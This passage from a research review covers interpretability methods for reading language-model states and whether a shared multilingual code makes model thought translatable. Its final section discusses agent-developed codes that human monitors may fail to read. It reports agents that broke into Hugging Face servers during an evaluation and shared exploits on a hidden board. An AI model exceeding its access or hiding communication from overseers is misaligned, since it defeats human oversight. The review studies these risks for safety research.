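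The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser has to choose words, so it can't be trained simply by following the gradient. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction.

The loss L doesn't require the text to make sense. The verbaliser and reconstructor could learn a private code in which "blue blue seven" stands for a French poem, and the loss would still be low. L doesn't require the text to be true either. If the verbaliser named the same Korean king for every passage about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to treat the name as a sign of Korean history in general.

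Initial training on written descriptions and a penalty based on KL divergence help keep the text readable. Before the joint training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the corresponding states, and the reconstructor to produce the states from the descriptions. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The joint training, which included the KL penalty, raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. In this kind of training, such a penalty usually limits how far a model drifts from its starting point. In early experiments without the initial descriptions, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

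The verbaliser starts out by imitating the descriptions, which are one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the explanations or shuffling their order lowered the FVE only slightly, but writing quality declined steadily during training.

### English questions, Russian answers

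Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, a user wrote late at night about drinking vodka while unable to sleep, and the model answered in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

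They examined five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

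Gurnee and colleagues later gave the Russian conversation to an automated investigator that could use the Jacobian lens at one layer. It found no Russian words on the lists before "vodka", only translations of general concepts into several languages. One explanation is that the model represented something like "this person's first language is Russian", which no single token expresses. Another is that the verbaliser's output included guesses that went beyond what the state contained, since the verbaliser is a full language model. The training data shows that the autoencoder led the researchers to a real cause, but neither the data nor the champagne test proves that the state already represented Russian before "vodka". The champagne test only shows that the reply didn't depend on that word.

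### Changing the text to change the output

If an explanation describes what the model uses, editing it should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, which finished with "grab it", the explanation mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house", then reconstructed a state from each version. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gave a steering vector:

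h ← h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With enough strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, though, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Taking the difference cancels errors common to both reconstructions. A stricter test replaces the original state with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the same length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the team could use the layer at which earlier work had located the planned rhyme. A reconstruction can therefore replace the real state in at least one case, and the failure in Opus may come from the choice of layer as much as from the missing variance.

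The rhyme edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Opus give odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention any number.

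### Invented details

The explanations often contain confabulations, details that are plausible but false. In the couplet experiment, they quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation named a source that the text never mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted claims about the input from many explanations and had another model check them. General claims about the theme were right more often than specific ones about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

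Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, even as the FVE rose. FVE measures how well the text leads to the right vector, and text that names the wrong person from the right dynasty may score almost as well as text that names the correct person.

These checks work only for claims about the input, which researchers can compare with the original text. A claim that the model suspects a test or is planning a rhyme has to be checked another way, such as by steering. Nanda gives similar advice about the Jacobian lens, which he expects to be useful for generating hypotheses but to produce many false positives. The lens does take much less computation than an autoencoder. It worked nearly as well with ten text samples as with 1,000, while training an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

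### Explanations in another language

The autoencoders write English because they learned from English descriptions. To check whether the explanations contained a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also translated finished explanations into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the meaning of the text rather than its English wording.

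We would expect this result if languages shared an internal code, because the reconstructor is itself a multilingual model and has to turn a French explanation into nearly the same vector as the English original. But French is an easier test than Swahili would be, since it has plentiful training data and close ties to English.

The test also begins with an English text, so translation can't restore anything the verbaliser left out. Prose has an advantage over a word list here, because an English explanation can include a French speaker's choice of *tu* over *vous*. Whether it does depends on the verbaliser's limited space and its training on descriptions of mostly English-style features, such as register and sentence structure. A verbaliser trained on Japanese descriptions might mention politeness more often, because Japanese grammar marks it constantly.

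Training two verbalisers on the same states, one with English descriptions and one with Japanese, would test this. If both reached the same FVE but mentioned different things, the choice of language would affect which parts of a state readers notice. If Japanese explanations reconstructed states from Japanese text better, and English explanations did so for states from English text, the choice of language would also affect how much of a state an explanation could preserve.

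## Whether a shared code makes a model's thought translatable

If a model works in one internal code whatever language it reads, people might need only one translation of that code to follow what the model is computing. This hopeful argument has four premises:

1. The model uses a common code across human languages.
2. Whatever drives its behaviour passes through that code.
3. People can put the contents of the code into words.
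4. People can check whether a translation is right.

The argument needs all four. Even a perfect translation of the shared code wouldn't reveal a plan stored elsewhere in the model, and a fluent translation that nobody can check might be made up.

The evidence is strongest for the existence of a shared code. Patching experiments show that a model can use a concept taken from one language in place of the same concept in another, at least for common words in languages with plenty of training text. It is less clear that all the processing behind the model's behaviour uses this code. A model's persona varies between languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing fluent Spanish after researchers swapped its word-like representation of "Spanish" for "French".

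*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) points to a similar limit. It compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that their states are most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model arrives at an answer. The similarity is strongest on hard problems, where reasoning fails, and does not extend to the steps from question to answer. This evidence is indirect because the paper compares different models, not different languages within one model. But if a shared code worked the same way, a translation could show what a question is about without showing how the model will answer it.

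### A neutral code is not a human language

The opposing argument starts from the same evidence. A code that is equally close to Turkish, Korean and English isn't any of them, and it has no speakers or dictionary. On this view, the better the evidence for an interlingua, the more translation is still needed. Hand-written interlinguas involved the same trade-off between readability and neutrality. DLT used Esperanto, which people can read, while UNL used neutral concept numbers.

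Unlike an undeciphered script, a model comes with an interpreter. Its later layers translate the shared code into French or Korean whenever it writes, and the lens methods use that ability. But people most want a translation of what a model computes but doesn't write, and the later layers may not provide one. They are trained only to predict text, so they are unlikely to have learned to express a state that affects an answer without making any particular word more likely.

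A shared code centred on English would be easier to read, since researchers could take the lens's English words more or less at face value. It could also hide distinctions that English lacks. When a model reads a French text about a *fleuve*, the lens may return "river" whether the model has lost the distinction from *rivière* by pivoting through English or still represents it in a state that lies close to English labels. In both cases, the reader sees an ordinary English word, which gives less reason than an unfamiliar symbol would to suspect that something is missing.

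Reading the same state with several vocabularies would expose some of these gaps, as the Chinese phrases in Qwen's vocabulary did. It wouldn't help with distinctions that none of those languages makes.

### Comparing models with human brains

Whether people can put the code into words depends partly on how closely it resembles their own way of representing meaning. In November 2026, *Nature Neuroscience* published a comparison between multilingual models and the brains of people who together speak 21 languages. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) explains that scientists already knew that all languages activate the same brain regions, but not whether those regions process every language in the same way.

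The researchers had described their method in an earlier short paper. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, used fMRI, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood flow. Speakers of 12 languages listened to a short passage in their native language, and 20 multilingual models produced vectors for the words in context. The team then fitted a linear formula,

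ŷ(t) = w · x(t),

where x(t) is the model's vector for the words heard around time t, ŷ(t) is the predicted activity of the brain's language areas and w is a list of weights.

In the important test, weights fitted on 11 languages predicted brain activity in speakers of the twelfth better than chance, even across language families. Weights fitted on existing data, including recordings of people reading or hearing English, also predicted the responses of new participants who spoke nine other languages. Transfer between languages was strongest for the models that placed translations closest together. Word length and frequency didn't explain the results, and the team found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did, so they concluded that the shared component is mostly meaning.

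A reviewer of the 2025 preprint, in *Open reviews* (2025), found the results compelling overall but questioned several of its methods. The researchers located each person's language areas with an English test, which might favour areas that bilingual people use for both languages. They averaged activity over all the language areas and participants into a single series. They also left out participants whose responses did not correlate with those of others hearing the same passage, which the reviewer thought might exclude as much as two-thirds of the original data.

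In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared models each trained on a different language with brain recordings of people hearing the same story in English, Chinese or French. The models' middle layers resembled each other, and weights fitted to predict brain activity from a model's representations in listeners of one language also predicted activity in listeners of another. This kind of transfer therefore does not require a multilingual model.

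Studies of bilingual people also find differences within the shared structure. In Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026), English–Chinese bilinguals represented meaning largely the same way in both languages, with finer differences that depended on the language. In the recordings from individual brain cells described in Dolan's *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (2026), each language had its own pattern of activity, but the relations between word meanings stayed the same. If that is right, a decoder fitted to a person's brain activity in English might need adjusting before it worked for Spanish, much as English word vectors need rotating to match Spanish ones. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, apparently about the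 same recordings, reports that there were only four participants.

The brain studies show that models and people share some representation of meaning, which is encouraging for readability. They can't show how much of a model's code is humanlike, because the formula predicts brain activity from the model's state x, and the fitting gives little weight to any part of x that doesn't help. A model in which 100 of 4,000 coordinates resembled human meaning, and the rest resembled nothing in the brain, could predict brain activity as well as a model whose whole code was humanlike. Predicting the model's states from brain activity would be a stricter test, but fMRI is so noisy that a failure would be hard to interpret.

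The fit also depends on the model's training data. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared seven models with brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

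| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (about 90% English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (about 55% Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models have the same architecture, so the reversal probably comes from their training text. We would expect it if Llama-2 represented Chinese content in a space shaped by English, but also if it processed Chinese poorly. The comparison covers only three languages, each recorded at a different institution.

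### Whether different models converge

If separately trained models arrive at the same code, one translation might serve for all of them. The code would also be more likely to reflect the world that people talk about, and less likely to consist of one network's quirks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as models become more capable, they converge toward a common statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, or on images instead of text. Its evidence was that vision and language models represented matching images and captions more similarly as the models improved.

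Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. With a fixed number of samples, the CKA of two unrelated sets of vectors rises with the number of coordinates. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

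To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the best score and repeated this many times. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. If a small model scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.25, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a τ of 0.375, both have a calibrated score of 0.20, and the apparent improvement disappears.

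They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure is the fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models share, which would be about 1% (10/1,023) by chance. Its correlation with capability stayed at about 0.85. As capability rose, the models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker kind of convergence Aristotelian.

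The correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed in October that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove the trend in CKA, so it is still unclear whether the overall structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global structure.

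*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic objection that researchers must decide which differences between two models to ignore before asking whether the models converge. If they allow any linear transformation and the sample is small, almost any two sets of vectors match, but if they require identical distances, models of different widths can hardly ever match. The same problem arose with CCA and CKA in comparisons between languages.

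Similarity may also have little to do with learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so some of the similarity comes from the architecture. However, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what models converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution is not a representation.

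The vec2vec method avoids the argument over similarity scores by using the common structure to translate between models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text. The two models embedded different texts, so the network had no matching pairs to learn from. It converts both sets of embeddings into a shared space and back out again. As with the unsupervised word translation of 2017, a second network is trained to distinguish converted vectors from real ones. Training also requires that a vector translated into the other model's space and back returns to its starting point, and that translation preserves the similarities between texts.

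The table shows how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any other text's. The questions and the medical records each had 8,192 candidates.

| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records | Questions, without translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% | 0% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

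The first row is the impressive result because the two models' original vectors had nothing obvious in common. GTE's and Stella's vectors were already so similar that they needed no translation. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec only on the questions and answers, and its translations from GTR to E5 almost completely failed on medical records. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts.

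This is the strongest support for the idea that one translation could serve several models. After converting an unknown model's vectors into a familiar model's space, Jha and colleagues could use an existing tool to recover information about the original texts, such as the topic of an email. But the method assumes that both models embed texts in the same language. Embedding models also have much the same purpose, which is to place texts with similar meanings close together, while the states in the middle of a chatbot have many other uses. And the recovered information was about texts that people had written, so the result doesn't show that the same approach could recover a conclusion the model had reached by itself.

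### Concepts without a human word

Nearly all the evidence for a shared, readable code comes from tests on translated sentences, dictionary nouns, exam questions and stories, all of which people had already put into words. These tests therefore don't measure how many concepts a model uses that people have no words for. Suppose a model uses 1,000 concepts that people have words for and 200 that they don't. Translated sentences might show that all 1,000 are shared and readable, but they would show the same thing if the model used 2,000 concepts without words instead of 200.

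Even within human language, this kind of test favours what translates easily. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* notes that some culturally bound words are hard to translate and that the word for a rose suggests romance in some languages but not in others. A test set of translation pairs tends to omit such words or ignore such differences in association.

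But a language can often describe a concept it has no word for. English has no word for *Waldeinsamkeit*, but "the feeling of being alone in the woods" conveys most of it. The objection is serious only for concepts that can't be described in a reasonable length. For example, a model might group texts by a combination of hundreds of small statistical cues that predicts the next word well but corresponds to nothing people notice.

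The objection applies less to methods that start from the model's states. A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone naming them first, and a natural language autoencoder has to describe whatever states it receives. A concept without a human description might appear as a feature that people can't label, or as part of a state that can't be rebuilt from the description. Neither would prove that such a concept exists, since noise and poor descriptions have the same effect.

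Researchers could narrow this down by selecting features that are active in many languages, describing each as well as they can, and measuring how well each description predicts where the feature is active in new text. They would then remove the features one at a time and measure how much the model's answers change. If the badly described features mattered as much as the well described ones, people would lack words for a substantial part of what drives the model's behaviour.

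### What a correct translation would be

Even if people can put a model's state into words, they still have to know whether the words are right, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there may be no single right answer. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, because the parts are present whenever the rabbit is. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but they must first decide which expression means "the same", and a different decision can make the other translation fit. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still contradict each other.

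Researchers who study neural networks have more evidence than this linguist. They can read every number in the network, change it and run the model again. If a state could mean either "this person's first language is Russian" or "reply in Russian", they can test which by inserting it into a prompt that asks where the person grew up. This extra evidence doesn't answer Quine's argument, because he believed that even all the physical facts about the speakers would not settle which translation is correct. It does make the remaining disagreement less important, since anyone who only wants to know what the model will do can use either of two translations that predict the same behaviour after every possible change to the network.

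In practice, researchers test a few hundred prompts, and two translations that match on those prompts may differ on others. Suppose a feature is active for every rabbit in the test data and would also be active for a hare seen at dusk. The feature could mean "rabbit", in which case its response to the hare is an error, or it could mean "rabbit or hare at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis has no way to solve it, because similarity between models doesn't determine what their states are about. The paper suggests studying what a representation does in a task.

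Andreas, Dragan and Klein had already defined translation in this way for machines. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied pairs of neural networks that learn to cooperate by exchanging vectors. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. Nobody speaks both English and this "neuralese", so there is no parallel text. The researchers instead compared what a listener would believe after each message. If a speaker who observes xₐ sends message z to a listener who observes x_b, the listener's belief is

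β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b).

The mismatch between a message z and a possible translation z′ is

q(z, z′) = average of KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)),

taken over the situations in which speakers are likely to use them. The best translation is the one with the smallest mismatch.

One of their examples shows why beliefs make a better standard than actions. A speaker sees one of three shapes, and the listener must pull a lever for "large" or "small". The speaker's language has a word for each shape, while the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The few-sided shape is large, and so is the hexagon, but the other many-sided shape is small. If the three are equally likely, the messages lead to these beliefs:

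| Message | Few-sided, large | Hexagon, large | Other many-sided, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "many" | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a mismatch of log 2 (0.69), while "few" gives an infinite one. But only "few" guarantees that the listener chooses the right lever, so a translator judged by the listener's actions would choose "few" even though it is false. Andreas and colleagues judged translations by belief because they wanted people to form true beliefs about how the networks work.

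They also proved a limit on how much performance this choice can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most D, an ideally rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. With a D of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. In the hexagon example the limit is 1.18, which is more than the maximum reward, so the guarantee is uninformative there. In their experiments, this method outperformed a more conventional translation criterion, both when the two kinds of player cooperated and when the task was to infer what the speaker had observed.

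The method needs a list of the situations a message could describe and a record of what people say in them. A driving game provides both, but no such list exists for everything a chatbot might represent while answering a legal question. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this requirement and uses its reconstructor as the listener. But an invented detail that hardly affects the reconstruction can still mislead a human reader.

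A more direct check would be to give people the explanations and ask them to predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt. A false explanation can still lead to a correct prediction, as "few" does in the game with the lever, so the questions would have to vary. If listeners also had to give the number of sides, "few" would fail.

### Training that moves the code away from language

Everything so far assumes a model that has learned to read and write human text, which tends to keep its code close to what people say. Some kinds of training could weaken that connection. When a model reasons in writing, only the token it has chosen passes from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most 17 bits per step. Researchers have also built models that feed the final state back in as the next input. A state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold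 up to 64,000 bits, although a model couldn't use most of them reliably. The intermediate steps in these models don't have to correspond to words, so a lens that depends on the model's vocabulary may show little that is meaningful.

Messages between agents can also move away from ordinary language, even without further training. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, had pairs of language models treat a fictional alien, the Veyru. One agent sees the symptoms and the other has the instructions for treatment, so they have to communicate. Each character costs a second. With a budget of 2,000 characters, agents based on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote English. With 150 characters and a chance to discuss each round afterwards, they developed codes. These three messages all give the instruction to play a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting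 from the left:

- "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" (Opus 4.7)
- "T1 lf gnt 12s" (Sonnet 4.6)
- "@L12gA" (GPT-5.4)

The codes had something like a grammar. Agents could often produce and understand new combinations of pieces, and they rarely put the pieces in the wrong order. The pressure to be brief was enough to produce such codes, since no one was monitoring the agents and they had no reason to hide anything. But most attempts with the small budget still failed, and two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, never developed a code.

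Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as incomprehensible to humans. Their main measure is how badly GPT-2, an old model trained mostly on English, predicts the messages. This perplexity rose from about 320 to 1,700, but it measures distance from ordinary English, so a list of serial numbers would also score highly. Their other results suggest that people could learn to read the codes. The researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that was given up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the agents had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they were given, and they sent messages such as "P7?" in response to unfamiliar symbols. Even Llama 3.3 learned some of the codes this way. A human monitor could likewise match messages to actions, and could also read the discussions, which had no length limit.

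Such codes have also appeared outside controlled experiments. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), OpenAI agents that broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation developed a shorthand on a hidden message board, where they shared ways to exploit the system.

In the same month, Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported on a study by the start-up Emergence. It said that agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models had developed shorthand and given words new meanings, and that up to half of their messages were unintelligible to people. The agents operate in a persistent simulated world that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues built to study behaviour over weeks or months (*Emergence World*, 2026).

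SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post that draws on the *Guardian*'s report, gives an example. The agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that others would check an agent's record and that reputation accumulates. Someone evidently worked out this meaning from how the agents used the phrase, which supports the post's case against a secret language. "Up to half" is also a maximum, and a person who opens a long conversation in the middle may be confused by messages they could have followed if they had read from the start.

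But the phrase consists of ordinary English words, so a monitor could read it without noticing that it had acquired a special meaning. A strange code like "@L12gA" doesn't have this problem. The same problem could arise inside a model if further training changed what a state does while the lens kept returning the same word for it.

These studies concern messages, not internal states. An agent that writes "@L12gA" may still represent "left" and "gentle" with the same features it uses for English. Its states would then be easier to read than its messages. Researchers could test this by patching the state for the "L" into an English prompt and checking whether the model writes "left". In GlossoGen, the agents learned their codes from the conversation, and their weights never changed. Models rewarded for short messages over millions of training conversations might develop new features as well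 as new abbreviations, and existing tools might not be able to translate those features.
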